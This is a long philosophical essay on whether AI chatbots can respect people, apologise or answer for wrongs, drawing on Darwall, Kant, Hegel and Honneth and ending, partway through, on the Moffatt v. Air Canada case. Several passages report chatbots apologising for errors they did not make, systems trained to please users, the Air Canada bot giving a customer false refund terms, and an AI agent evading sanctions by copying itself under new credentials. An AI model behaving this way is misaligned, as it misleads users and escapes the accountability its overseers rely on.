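# Can an AI system respect the people it serves?

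## What respect and recognition mean

Respect for persons is the idea that every human being has a standing that others must take into account, whatever they think of that person's talents or conduct. Recognition, a related idea from German philosophy, means taking someone to be a person of a certain standing and treating them accordingly. Philosophers developed both ideas with human beings in mind. People now also bring complaints, worries and requests for advice to AI systems, and some of them expect respect as well as help. Whether a machine can give respect, or only the people and institutions behind the machine can, depends a good deal on what respect is.

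Suppose a woman tells an AI assistant that her manager presented her report to the board as his own work. The assistant replies that this was unfair to her and that her anger makes sense. It asks whether she wants help writing to the manager or would rather talk it through first. This reply may express the respect of the model, of the developer that trained it, or of the deployer, the organisation that gave her access to it, which might be her own employer. Or it may express nobody's respect and only resemble what a respectful person would write.

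### Two kinds of respect

People say that everyone deserves respect simply as a person, but they also say that respect has to be earned. The American philosopher Stephen Darwall addressed this puzzle in a 1977 article, "Two Kinds of Respect", arguing that the word covers two different attitudes. Lingle's *Rethinking Respect* summarises and then criticises his answer.

Recognition respect is a disposition to give something its proper weight in deciding how to act. A driver can have it for the law, and a doctor for a patient's refusal of treatment. Recognition respect for a person means giving their status as a person its proper weight, and everyone has an equal claim to it. Appraisal respect is a good opinion of someone's conduct or character. It comes in degrees, and people can earn it and lose it. Someone can easily have one kind of respect without the other. For example, they can respect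 a friend's decision to quit a job, by not interfering, while thinking the decision foolish.

Recognition respect requires the assistant in the example to give weight to the woman's account and let her decide what happens next. The assistant doesn't need a high opinion of her report, which it has not read. Praise is different from this kind of respect, and a system trained partly on users' approval gives praise easily.

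Lingle finds the division useful but incomplete. If the two attitudes have nothing in common, calling both "respect" looks like a pun. She also doubts that a good opinion is enough for respect of any kind. In one of her examples, a man called Stony admires the virtues of a woman called Saint but does not care at all what she thinks of him. He takes her approval and disapproval as he would corrections from a maths tutor. Stony appraises Saint highly, but it sounds wrong to say that he respects her. Lingle proposes that respect, in its basic form, is an inclination to try to see things as another person sees them, because one values that person's perspective. The respecter must also be open to being influenced by that perspective, but need not end up agreeing with it.

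### Demands and second-personal reasons

Darwall later came to think that recognition respect for persons has a more definite structure, which he set out in a 2006 book, *The Second-Person Standpoint*, and more briefly in an article for lawyers, *Law and the Second-Person Standpoint* (Darwall 2007). In his example, a man has stepped on your foot, and you can give him a reason to move in two quite different ways.

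You can appeal to the sympathy of someone who could end your pain. If he sees that you are in pain and wants it to stop, he will think of the pain as a bad thing that he happens to be well placed to end. Anyone else who could end it would have the same reason to do so. You need not speak to him, since a whimper would do, and he need not take anything on your authority.

You can also demand that he get off. Your demand gives him a reason that concerns him in particular, because he is the one doing it to you. He can accept this reason only if he accepts that you have the authority to make the demand, and therefore that you will have grounds for complaint if he stays. Darwall calls this a second-personal reason, meaning one that exists because a person with the authority to make a claim on someone else does so. Standing is the authority to make claims on others and hold them to account.

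Either reason can lead the man to move his foot, but they differ in what follows if he refuses. If sympathy was his only reason to move it, he has failed to improve the world when he could have. If you had a valid claim, he has wronged you, and you may resent it, ask for an apology, or let him off. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Second Person Standpoint* retells the book's military example. A private who ignores a sergeant's valid order to do push-ups has done more than make a mistake; in some sense he has wronged the sergeant, because his reason to obey didn't depend on the good that push-ups do.

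Darwall builds the account from four notions, each defined in terms of the others: practical authority, responsibility to someone, a valid claim, and a second-personal reason. Having authority over someone, for example, means that they have a second-personal reason to comply with your valid claims and are responsible to you for doing so. Darwall concludes that an argument cannot reach a conclusion involving these notions unless its premises already involve one of them. Facts about how much better the world would be if people never stepped on each other's feet cannot establish that you have a right not to have yours stepped on. This does not refute moral theories that look to consequences, but their defenders have to begin from people's authority to make claims on each other.

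Another example in Darwall's article matters a great deal for machines. Darwall imagines a person who gives a rule against stepping on feet more weight than anything else, but denies that anyone has the authority to demand that he follow it. He holds himself accountable to nobody, not even God. According to Darwall, although this person never steps on anyone's feet, he respects the rule and not the people, because he recognises no authority that they have as persons. Logical consistency is similar, in that reason requires you not to contradict what follows from what you know, but a stranger normally has no standing to demand this of you.

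In *From the Second Person*, an interview with 3:AM, Darwall used the interview itself as an example of a second-personal reason. The interviewer asked him questions and expected him to treat the asking as at least some reason to answer. A question typed to a chatbot has the same form, though some philosophers argue that a chatbot cannot reciprocate the second-personal relation.

Darwall's distinction also applies to what an assistant might write to the woman with the stolen report. "That must have been painful" responds to her distress, while "He owed you the credit, and you are entitled to ask for it" recognizes her standing to make a claim against the manager. Neither sentence establishes whether she has any standing against the assistant itself, for instance to demand that it not mislead her and to hold it accountable if it does.

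### Kant on ends and means

Darwall draws on Immanuel Kant, whose *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) contains the best-known principle of respect for persons. This principle, the formula of humanity, requires each of us to treat humanity, in ourselves and in everyone else, always at the same time as an end and never merely as a means. Kant uses "humanity" to mean, roughly, the capacity to set oneself goals and act on reasons.

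Kant objects only to treating people "merely" as means. People often use one another as means. A passenger uses a bus driver to get to town, and the driver uses the passengers to earn a living. Kant accepts this because each side knows what is going on and can go along with it for their own reasons. Treating someone merely as a means is using them in a way that bypasses their own judgement, or that they could not agree to. Kant's example is a man who borrows money on a promise to repay it that he knows he will not keep. The lender might happily have given the money away, but he cannot consent to a plan that works only if he doesn't know about it.

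In *A Conversive Theory of Respect* (2021), the Irish philosopher Philip Pettit explains what counts as bypassing someone's judgement. He starts from the fact that human beings can change each other's minds by offering reasons. On his account, to respect people is to be committed to dealing with them in that way, instead of producing beliefs and choices in them by whatever means work. Pettit counts it as interference to remove one of a person's options, to replace it (by attaching a threat, for example), or to misrepresent it, which includes deception and manipulation. A reward that the person is free to turn down does not interfere. Nor does a nudge, such as making one option the default, as long as there has to be some default and the arrangement does not mislead. He also counts it as disrespect to lower a person's status without interfering with their choices, by shunning them, ridiculing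 them, or talking about them as if they were not in the room.

So a company can make money from its users without treating them merely as means. A user becomes an optimization target when the company trains its system to increase the user's measurable reactions, such as ratings or time spent. The charge of treating users merely as means begins to fit when the system does this by methods that would stop working if the user saw them clearly. Most real cases will be less clear than that of the lying borrower.

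### Hegel and Honneth on recognition

Kant's formula can bind a person even if nobody else follows it. G. W. F. Hegel, by contrast, argues in the *Phenomenology of Spirit* (1807) that people become conscious of themselves as free beings only if another free being acknowledges them as such, not by looking inward. The acknowledgement has to run both ways because "action from one side only would be useless", as Hegel puts it in a passage quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social and Political Recognition*. In this mutual recognition, each party accepts the other as entitled to give recognition.

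Hegel argues for this by describing how one-sided recognition fails. Two people meet, and each wants the other to acknowledge him as free without doing the same in return. They fight, and each risks his life to show that he values his freedom above staying alive. If one of them dies, the survivor has nobody left to acknowledge him. If one gives in, he becomes the slave and the other the master, and the master seems to have what he wanted. But the master cannot value the slave's acknowledgement, because he regards the slave as little more than a thing and therefore as no judge of who is free. The slave also speaks under threat, so he would say the same words whatever he thought.

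Later writers have turned this into a general condition. The Finnish philosopher Heikki Ikäheimo, whose definition the encyclopedia cites, says that in recognition one person takes another to have a certain status, and the other takes the first to be a relevant judge. A king who punishes any subject who fails to honour him gets no recognition from the honours. The slave has a good mind, but the position the master has put him in undermines his acknowledgement. An assistant whose developer has trained it to please would raise a similar worry even if everyone agreed that it had a mind.

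Philosophers disagree about how mutual recognition must be. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recognition*, some use a wide notion, on which one can recognise an animal or even a landscape by responding properly to what is valuable in it. Most theorists use a narrow notion, on which a being can give recognition only if it can realise that the other is free and equal, and that this places obligations on both. The wide notion lets more things receive recognition, but it is less helpful in deciding what can give it, which is the harder question about machines.

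The German philosopher Axel Honneth made Hegel's idea into a theory of modern society in *The Struggle for Recognition* (1992). He distinguishes three forms of recognition and ties each to a way in which people relate to themselves:

- **Love**, in families and friendships, answers to a particular person with particular needs. It supports self-confidence, a basic trust in one's own needs and feelings.
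- **Legal respect** gives everyone the same rights as a being capable of running their own life. It supports self-respect.
- **Esteem** goes to people for what they achieve or contribute. It supports self-esteem.

Honneth's legal respect resembles Darwall's recognition respect, and his esteem resembles Darwall's appraisal respect, though neither match is exact. Honneth's category of love has no counterpart in Darwall's 1977 article.

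These links to the self explain why theorists of recognition take its absence so seriously. They argue that misrecognition, which is treatment that denies or distorts a person's standing or identity, can damage that person's ability to see their own life and projects as worth anything. The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor called recognition a "vital human need". Theorists usually cite Frantz Fanon's writings on colonialism and racism as evidence for the worst cases. The claim that misrecognition causes this damage is plausible as a general claim about psychology, but the harm must vary a good deal with who withholds the recognition and how often.

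The woman with the report has lost esteem in Honneth's sense, because someone else got the credit for her work. She may also have lost some respect, if the manager thought she was someone who could be treated that way. A considerate reply from an assistant may help her think clearly about what happened, but it cannot restore her esteem. That would have to come from the manager, the board or her colleagues, because they count as judges of her work.

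### Do the two traditions coincide?

Darwall and the followers of Hegel both base morality on a relation between two people. A 2018 conference at Yale brought the two accounts together and led to a special issue of the *European Journal of Philosophy*. Its introduction, *The struggle for recognition and the authority of the second person* (Khurana, 2021), describes a deep affinity between them. In both, I cannot get what I want from you without granting you something of the same kind. When I make a claim on you, I have to credit you with the ability and authority to assess it, or I would only be pushing you around. When I want your recognition, I have to regard you as someone able to give it.

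Thomas Khurana lists three contrasts between Darwall's account and the Hegelian one. First, Darwall's is narrower, since it deals with people's accountability to each other and leaves love and esteem aside. Second, Darwall thinks people form a moral community just by being able to address claims to one another, while Honneth thinks they can address such claims only because they already share a more concrete way of life. Third, the accounts treat conflict differently. Darwall asks what anyone who makes a claim must presuppose, while the Hegelians hold that people first had to fight for mutual recognition and still fight over its terms.

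In the same issue, Darwall proposed that Honneth's recognition theory explain how societies change and that Darwall's own theory supply the moral foundations. Honneth rejected the proposal, arguing that recognition theory has its own moral foundations.

Robert Stern separates recognition from second-personal claims more sharply than Khurana does. In *Is Hegelian recognition second-personal?*, Stern (2021) accepts that anyone who makes a second-personal claim must recognise the person they address, but he argues that we can recognise someone fully without granting them any authority to hold us to account.

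Stern's main evidence is a passage much later in the *Phenomenology* than the master and slave. A man who has followed his conscience and broken the moral rules confesses to another man who has been judging him. He expects a confession in return, since the judge has similar failings. The judge refuses, and Hegel calls him the "hard heart". Eventually the hard heart breaks and the two forgive each other, which Hegel presents as the achievement of mutual recognition. Many readers, among them Molly Farneth, take the scene to mean that each accepts the other as a judge, which would make the recognition fully second-personal. Stern replies that a person can forgive either by waiving their authority to condemn or by seeing that, being no better, they never had that authority. He thinks Hegel means the second kind of forgiveness, in which the two men recognise each other as fellow sinners and give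 up judging.

Stern reads the fight between master and slave in the same light. On this reading, each fighter wants proof that he is more than an animal attached to its life, rather than authority over the other. The textual case is weaker here, and Stern allows that Terry Pinkard's reading, on which the fight is about authority, is one way of taking a very difficult text. He also restricts his argument to Darwall's original theory, and notes that Darwall has since widened it to include love. The disagreement is therefore narrower than it first appears. Both sides accept that Hegelian recognition is mutual, and Stern has his own argument that it must be, which is that if I treat you as a tool, I can hardly expect you to see me as anything more than the user of a tool.

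If Stern is right, there are two separate abilities to look for in a machine. On Darwall's account, the question is whether it can accept that people have authority over it and answer to them. On Hegel's, as Stern reads it, the question is whether it can see a person whole, as someone like itself. It is unclear what "like itself" would mean for an AI system.

### Attitude, conduct and institution

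Three views of what respect consists in run through all this, and they disagree about where to look for it.

The attitude view holds that respect requires a mind that takes the person to matter. Ordinary language gives this view some support. Dall'Agnol (2017), in *Respect in Kant's Tugendlehre*, quotes the philosopher Allan Gibbard's remark that respect is something an action can show and not a property the action has. If an action shows respect, the respect must exist separately from the action. Darwall's example of the man who avoids stepping on people's feet also supports the view, because his behaviour is faultless but he lacks respect. Similarly, Lingle describes an employee who works hard to see things from her boss's point of view because she wants a promotion. She takes up his perspective without valuing it, so she does not respect him in Lingle's sense.

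Someone who holds this view would want evidence about whether something inside the system represents the woman as a person with a claim and shaped the reply, or whether the system simply continued the text in a likely way. The wording cannot settle this, because developers train these systems on large amounts of human writing, in which considerate replies to injured people are common. We would therefore expect considerate wording whether or not the system represented her that way.

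The conduct view holds that respect consists in how a person is reliably treated, whatever lies behind the treatment. Lingle partly supports this view. She says that one can treat a person with respect without having the attitude, by acting as one would if one had it, much as one can treat someone with love without loving them. But she considers this less than full respect, since a person who behaves well without the attitude "merely" treats others with respect. She also thinks the attitude matters when things go wrong, because the injured person then expects an apology which shows that the offender understands the objection from the injured person's point of view.

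Pettit explains what "reliably" means here by comparing respect with friendship. Someone who is friendly only while it suits them is not really a friend, and the same is true of respect. Real respect would have continued even if convenience, mood or profit had been different. Hegel's master does not respect the slave in this sense even when he is kind, because he can stop talking and use force whenever he likes, and the slave has to choose his words with that in mind.

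Pettit does not fully support the conduct view, however. He requires the respecter to act intentionally and willingly, and he limits respect to adult, able-minded human beings "or similar agents". He does allow a person to act from unthinking habit, provided a warning sign would make them stop and reconsider.

On the conduct view, then, one considerate reply is very weak evidence of respect. An evaluator would need many conversations, chosen so that respect is sometimes difficult. The evaluator could then check whether the assistant stays considerate when the user is rude, whether it tells the woman about any weak spot in her complaint when she would plainly rather hear that she is right, and whether it still leaves the decision to her when another answer would keep her typing for longer.

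The institutional view holds that any respect or disrespect comes from the organisation that builds or deploys the system. Pettit thinks that corporate bodies can respect individuals because they consist of individuals organised to act together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports more dispute about whether corporations and states can recognise anyone in the proper sense, or whether this is only a way of speaking about what their members do. There is broader agreement that an institution, such as a constitution, can disrespect people, because it regulates what they may do and expresses the attitudes of those who designed it and those who maintain it. An AI system is also a human product, so an argument of the same form would apply to it.

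Most of the evidence would then be outside the conversation. It would include what the developer rewarded in training, how the deployer told the system to handle a complaint about a manager, and who else can read what the woman wrote. If the advice is bad and she complains, it would also include whether anyone at either company replies, and whether that person has the power to put things right.

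## A complaint made to a chatbot: can the machine acknowledge it?

Suppose a man takes two days off work to wait for a new fridge, and it doesn't arrive on either day. He complains through the chat window on the shop's website. Within a minute, a chatbot replies that it is truly sorry, refunds the delivery charge and offers a new date. The man has most of what he asked for, but he may still feel that he hasn't complained to anybody.

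Van der Rijt, Coelho Mollo and Vaassen (2025), three philosophers at Umeå University in Sweden, think he would be right. *AI Mimicry and Human Dignity*, which came out in the *Journal of Applied Philosophy* in February 2026, discusses customer service as one of four everyday uses of chatbots. They argue that a person who complains seeks both a remedy and a sincere acknowledgement of the wrong. In their view, the refund is a remedy, but the automatic apology is not a sincere acknowledgement. They also conclude that the man fails to respect himself if he treats the chatbot as someone who could have acknowledged the wrong sincerely.

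Not every customer wants both an apology and compensation. *Chatbot apologies* (Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz, 2025) mentions an experiment by Min Kyung Lee and collaborators on service robots that make mistakes. People who saw service as a relationship responded particularly well to an apology from the robot, while people with a more utilitarian outlook responded better to compensation. So a refund may be enough for some customers. For van der Rijt and colleagues, the people who liked the apology are the more troubling group, because they accepted something that the robot couldn't give.

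### What a chatbot's apology lacks

In October 2024 a user began a new conversation with Microsoft's Copilot by saying that it had answered a question wrongly the other day and that the mistake had cost $130. Copilot replied that it was really sorry, that it understood how frustrating this was, and that the user's trust was important to it. It also asked what the question had been about. Magnus and colleagues use this exchange, among others, to show how readily chatbots apologise, in this case for an answer Copilot could not identify.

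Magnus and colleagues compare replies like Copilot's with an ideal that the philosopher Nick Smith calls the categorical apology. Its twelve features include getting the facts right, accepting blame as the one responsible, naming the moral principle that was broken, feeling sorrow or guilt, and committing not to repeat the offence when the chance next arises. At the other extreme is the recorded message in which a bank apologises for keeping you on hold. Magnus and colleagues call this a rote apology, and the bank could replace it with music without much loss. They group Copilot's reply with the recording, though it is longer and warmer, because Copilot feels no sorrow and its words commit it to nothing.

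Smith's list describes an ideal, however, and many good human apologies lack several of its features. A stronger objection is that chatbots, according to Magnus and colleagues, tend to apologise whenever a user complains, whether or not the complaint has any basis. A person who did this might be polite, or eager for peace, but nobody would take their apologies as admissions of anything. This objection doesn't depend on any theory of the mind, and anyone can test it by complaining to a chatbot about a mistake it did not make.

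It is also a fault that developers could fix. A better chatbot might check the records and tell the man that snow closed the roads on Tuesday but the shop forgot him on Thursday. Its apology for Thursday would then give him some information about what happened. Magnus and colleagues think future chatbots may match the regret they express to the gravity of the mistake and credibly signal that they will avoid similar errors, but doubt that even such a system could share a commitment to the moral principles it cites.

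They also argue that an apology requires beliefs about oneself. To apologise for something, a person has to believe that they did it, and a model that writes "I" because the word is common in its training text doesn't thereby believe anything about itself. This argument is harder to assess, because a chatbot can often tell which lines of a conversation are its own and correct them, and it is unclear how much more a belief about oneself involves.

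The fridge complaint raises a difficulty that the Copilot exchange doesn't. The chatbot did not lose the fridge, but a human helpdesk employee wouldn't have lost it either. She would apologise on the shop's behalf, probably from a script, and might not care much. If her apology still counts as an acknowledgement, then sincere feeling can't be all that matters. But she does understand what two wasted days are like. She could drop the script and tell her manager that the complaint is justified, and if she were rude to the man, she would owe him an answer herself. Whether a chatbot can legally speak for the shop is a separate question, about who pays when it is wrong.

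### The argument from reciprocity

Van der Rijt and colleagues start from a second-personal idea of respect like Darwall's. Their argument has four steps:

1. Second-personal respect presupposes reciprocity, meaning that each side can recognise the other's standing.
2. Only a moral agent can do its part in this. A moral agent is a being that can act for moral reasons and answer for what it does.
3. Chatbots imitate the way moral agents talk, but they lack the moral and rational capacities that respect requires.
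4. People have a duty to respect their own dignity. Those who treat a chatbot as an equal offer it a respect that it cannot return, and so fail in that duty.

People slip into this easily because we tend to see human qualities in anything that talks, and companies appear to design chatbots to encourage it. Because the argument is about how users behave, it can apply even to someone who would say, if asked, that a chatbot is only software.

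Van der Rijt and colleagues draw a comparison with Incitatus, the horse that the Roman emperor Caligula, according to an old story, meant to make a consul. A senator who addressed the horse as a consul would lower himself, however well the horse behaved. The horse would intend no insult, but it could not return the courtesy.

They distinguish "innocent" requests to a chatbot from "slippery" ones, and object only to the slippery ones, which treat the chatbot as someone with standing. "Show me my order history" is innocent because it could just as well be a button, so typing it grants the chatbot no standing. "Please try to see this from my side" is slippery because it makes sense only if the listener could take the man's side or refuse to. People can easily pass from one kind to the other in a chat window because they type both into the same box, in the same friendly English.

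### Whether respect has to be mutual

The reciprocity claim can only require that the other party be able to return respect, because people owe respect to plenty of others who don't return it, such as a contemptuous manager. Even that seems too strong for respect in general. Newborn babies and people with advanced dementia cannot hold anyone to account, and a theory that denied them respect would be a poor one. Van der Rijt and colleagues can reply that their premise covers only second-personal respect, and that we owe babies a great deal on other grounds. This reply seems fair, and it fits the helpdesk case, because a man with a complaint wants second-personal respect.

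Juchniewicz (2024), in *Towards (Unilateral) Recognition of "the Technological Other"*, argues that recognition can matter morally even when it is one-sided. She uses the term "adequate regard" for cases in which one party recognises another who is not aware of it. One of her examples is the American soldiers in Iraq who treated bomb-disposal robots as members of the team and even risked their lives for them. In her view, the robots' vulnerability moves people somewhat as an animal's suffering does.

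The soldiers show that people can recognise a machine that does not recognise them in return. The man with the fridge needs the machine to recognise him. Juchniewicz allows that one-way recognition may also run from machine to person. If so, a system that reliably gave his claim due weight might be giving him adequate regard, whatever he thought of the system. This is close to the conduct view of respect. It would make the handling of his complaint respectful, but the apology would still not be an admission by someone who sees that they owe him one.

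Brinck and Balkenius (2018), in *Mutual Recognition in Human-Robot Interaction*, keep recognition mutual and lower the requirements instead. They consider robots that work beside people, for instance by helping to carry something. The person and the robot identify each other as agents, confirm this with a look or a greeting, and then take turns leading. Mutual recognition has occurred once one of them shows that the other can influence its behaviour. The two are equals only in a "functional or practical" sense, relative to the task. A chatbot that asks for the order number, traces the fridge and improves its offer when the man objects would arguably meet these requirements.

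Brinck and Balkenius accept that this is not the equality that moral philosophers discuss, so it cannot supply an acknowledgement of wrong. But it suggests how the man could treat the chatbot as a partner in sorting out his delivery without treating it as his moral equal. Brinck and Balkenius also share part of the worry about dignity, arguing that robots that display emotions to make people attached to them play with users' feelings and deny them an equal standing. They fault the people behind the design, whereas van der Rijt and colleagues also fault the user.

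### Beliefs, reasons and moral agency

In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) defends the premise that chatbots are not moral agents and extends it to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. He argues that only an agent capable of commitments can be responsible for anything, and that such an agent must have thoughts that mean something to it and must regard its actions as its own. A thermometer that shows the wrong temperature has malfunctioned, but it hasn't made a mistake, because the reading means something only to the people who look at it. Keshet thinks a language model's sentences likewise mean something only to the people who read them. The model calculates a probability for each possible next word, and a procedure picks one at random according to those probabilities. He sees no decision in either step.

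Keshet is right that randomness is not choice. But a description of neurons firing wouldn't include choice either, so a description of the mechanism cannot settle the question by itself. His claim that sampling plays no role in training is also out of date. In reinforcement learning, now a standard stage of training, the model samples its own answers and training strengthens the ones that score well. His phrase for what training captures, "statistical regularities in language use", therefore no longer covers everything that shapes models, though this does not show that they have thoughts of their own.

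Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, looked for beliefs in models' behaviour. They gave a range of models 500 cases in each of three areas. The models had to judge whether a patient should have a test for kidney disease, whether a player in the deduction game Werewolf was the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment had produced the higher result. The researchers asked 16 questions about each case, some requiring a probability and others a decision or a bet. They inferred a single number, the model's degree of belief, from some of its answers and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked the answers correctly about 80 to 95 per cent of the time. Weaker models were much less predictable.

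*AI Wellbeing* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion on philosophical grounds. It argues that language agents can have beliefs and desires on many accounts of what those are. On one account, to believe something is to have an inner sentence with that content that helps cause what you do. Language agents fit this account unusually well because the sentences that guide them are in English.

These findings make it hard to say flatly, as Magnus and colleagues do, that chatbots have no beliefs. They are weaker evidence that a chatbot can mean an apology, because Smolin and Wilder measured beliefs about patients, players and experiments, and none about whether the model itself had done something wrong. An evaluator could use the same design to look for such beliefs, asking a model in many different ways whether it had made a mistake, owed the user a correction, and would defend its answer to a third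 party. If one underlying belief explained all the replies, an apology that fitted that belief would mean more than one that followed the user's mood.

Moral agency takes more than belief, because it involves acting for reasons. In *Against Coercion*, Sekatskaya (2026) takes the functionalist view that a mental state is whatever plays the right causal role, in a brain or in a computer. She argues that today's reasoning models already respond weakly to reasons and that this, together with a tendency towards self-preservation, makes them agents of an early kind. A system responds weakly to reasons if it acts differently in at least some situations where there is good reason to. A chatbot can do that. If the man points out that the refund went to a closed account, it will probably try another one.

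But this standard is low. Someone who responded to one good reason in a hundred would meet it, and we would hesitate to hold such a person responsible. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who developed the idea of responsiveness to reasons, require a regular and intelligible pattern of responses to reasons, including some moral ones. Sekatskaya herself reserves free intentional action for future systems with more continuity over time and a more stable personality.

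Current models look weak on this kind of stability. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research overview, distinguishes moral competence (skill in handling moral questions) from moral agency. One difficulty it mentions is that a model can answer from several incompatible moral standpoints and has no settled one. A chatbot might, for example, agree with the man that the shop wronged him, and an hour later agree with the shop that it didn't. Both replies might be well argued, but the man could not take either as the chatbot's own position.

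*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) places the obstacle outside the machine. On its account, people confer standing on one another within shared practices of giving and asking for reasons. They assess a model's outputs by the rules of those practices, but the model does not take part. If so, a model would not gain standing just by reasoning better, because people would also have to include it in those practices.

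In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) apply the philosopher John Rawls's conception of a person as someone with a capacity for a sense of justice and a capacity for a conception of the good. They argue that neither capacity requires the ability to feel, so an AI system without feelings could in principle be a person and make valid claims on others. They don't think current AI agents have these capacities, or that future ones will unless developers deliberately build them in.

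Van der Rijt and colleagues wrote about the chatbots of 2024. Newer systems seriously challenge their claim that chatbots lack the rational capacities for respect. The objections to their claim about moral capacities are much less serious, since they rely on a weak notion of responsiveness and on arguments about what is possible in principle. Their claims that second-personal respect must be mutual and that people owe respect to themselves are unaffected, because these do not depend on what machines can do. If a system did become a moral agent, their argument would support the opposite behaviour, since the user would then be right to treat it as an equal.

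### Does the user demean himself?

Whether a chatbot is a moral agent is a separate question from whether people treat it as one. Someone who asks a chatbot whether the law entitles him to compensation relies on its knowledge, as he might on a reference book. This gives it no authority over him, and he can check the answer. But if he asks whether he is being unreasonable, he may want a verdict from someone entitled to judge him. If he drops a justified complaint only because the chatbot told him he was making a fuss, he has harmed his own interests by giving it an authority it lacks.

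Politeness is weaker evidence. People type "please" out of habit, or because they don't want to get used to barking orders. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) points out that Kant had a similar thought about animals. He held that we have no duties to animals themselves, but that people who treat them badly may come to treat human beings badly. So the Kantian tradition, which supplies much of the modern idea of dignity, also contains a reason to be courteous to machines.

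Someone who really does treat a chatbot as an equal has made a mistake, but it isn't obvious that he has wronged himself. He doesn't lose standing by granting it to a thing that lacks it, just as a child loses nothing by treating her toys as guests at a tea party. Van der Rijt and colleagues could answer that dignity is partly a rank that sets persons above things, and that someone who treats a thing as his equal gives up that rank. Leibo and colleagues raise a related worry that a society might dilute the status of human beings if it extends the category of "person" to non-human entities. That worry is reasonable for a society, because status there depends on what people generally accept, but it is much less convincing for one person using a chatbot.

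The story of Caligula's horse also allows another explanation of what is degrading. The senators know that Incitatus is a horse. If they have to address it as a consul anyway, the emperor humiliates them by showing how little he thinks of their office. A senator who gave his own horse a title as a joke would suffer no indignity. Similarly, if the man can complain to the shop only through a chatbot, which invites him to explain how he feels, it is the shop that fails to respect him. Van der Rijt and colleagues are concerned about the growing pressure on people to deal with chatbots in this way, and that concern still applies even if users do not wrong themselves.

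Some behaviour towards chatbots does look like a failure of self-respect. A man might plead with the chatbot, apologise for bothering it, and thank it repeatedly for hearing a complaint that he had every right to make. But this behaviour would be just as servile towards a human clerk, who could respect him in return, so the chatbot's inability to respect him can't be what makes the behaviour servile.

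### What holding a machine to account would take

Suppose the chatbot itself wronged the man by telling him he had missed a deadline for compensation when he had not. He could hold it to account only if it understood his claim, changed its conduct in response, and had something at stake.

Understanding the complaint is the part of acknowledgement that current systems come closest to achieving. The chatbot has to recognize that the man is claiming it owed him accurate information, not just venting or reporting a bad experience. Capable models can draw this distinction and act on it, for instance by correcting the record. Keshet would deny that any of this means anything to the model. That matters a great deal if the man wants an acknowledgement, though it hardly matters for getting the deadline right.

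Whether a chatbot acknowledges a complaint by changing its conduct depends largely on why it changes. An essay from the William Temple Foundation, a British think tank, describes mutual recognition as a relationship in which either side can protest about its terms and the other gives the protest genuine weight, instead of treating it as a signal to adapt to. A chatbot that grows more apologetic as the customer grows angrier is adapting to a signal. To give the protest weight, it would have to respond to whether the customer is right, changing its answer when a calm customer shows that it was mistaken and keeping it when a furious customer is mistaken. An evaluator could test for that without settling anything about the machine's inner life.

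The change would also have to last. Magnus and colleagues point out that many chatbots keep nothing after a conversation ends, including any promise to do better. Agents that keep notes between sessions weaken this objection, but notes about one customer may not help the others. Somebody at the shop or the developer would normally have to rewrite the chatbot's instructions or retrain the model to stop it from giving everyone the same wrong deadline, which would make the reform the company's rather than the chatbot's.

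It is also unclear who would be reforming. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar hold that a person must persist over time, because people exercise a sense of justice over a whole life, but a single running copy of a model may last only minutes. Smolin and Wilder found that a model's beliefs shift as it reasons, so it sometimes makes sense to ascribe a belief to one running copy and not to the underlying model. The copy that gave the man the wrong deadline may be gone by the time another copy apologises for it.

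Leibo and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, propose giving AI agents something to lose. They regard personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society confers when doing so is useful, and they think a society can confer part of the bundle without deciding whether a machine is conscious. Courts already treat ships this way. If a ship's owner is out of reach, a court can arrest the ship and sell it to pay the claim. An AI agent could similarly have to hold a deposit or insurance, which it would forfeit if it did harm. They take up Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein's argument that sanctions cannot deter an AI without property because it has nothing to lose. They add that an agent might escape a sanction by copying itself and restarting under new credentials, so the scheme would need a reliable register of agents.

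A deposit would get the man his compensation, and it might make the agent more careful if the prospect of losing money affects what it does. But it would not get him an acknowledgement. Nobody expects an arrested ship to be sorry, and an agent that apologised to protect its deposit would be speaking under threat, like Hegel's slave. People usually have a different stake when they apologise, because they care what the other person thinks of them and may lose a friend or a customer if the apology fails. The shop can lose this man's custom, but the chatbot will go on answering other people's complaints whether he forgives it or not.

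## An airline's chatbot and its false promise: can a company answer through a machine?

A chatbot that cannot itself acknowledge a wrong might still deliver its company's acknowledgement, as a letter or a clerk reading from a script can. On the institutional view, any respect a customer receives through the chatbot comes from the company. A Canadian dispute over two plane tickets is a good test of this view, because the airline tried to disown what its chatbot had told a customer.

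### What the chatbot told Jake Moffatt

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day, according to *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Moffatt looked for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto on Air Canada's website. Moffatt asked the site's chatbot about bereavement fares, which are discounts for people travelling because of a death in the family. The chatbot replied that a customer who needed to travel immediately, or had already travelled, could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the date the ticket was issued. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to another page of the website with the airline's actual policy, which did not allow the discount to be claimed after the trip.

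Moffatt booked the outward flight for $794.98 and, a few days later, a return flight for $845.38. An Air Canada employee had said by phone that the reduced fare would be about $380 each way. Moffatt applied for the discount on 17 November and exchanged emails with the airline into February. After Moffatt sent a screenshot of the chat, an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", pointed out the link to the correct page, and wrote that the airline had noted the problem to update the chatbot. The airline didn't refund the difference but offered a $200 goodwill coupon, which Moffatt did not accept.

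Air Canada argued before the tribunal that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, wrote that the airline was in effect treating the chatbot as "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". This was Rivers's paraphrase, though many accounts attribute the idea to the airline. The airline's own argument was broader, because it would also have freed the airline from liability for what its human staff told customers.

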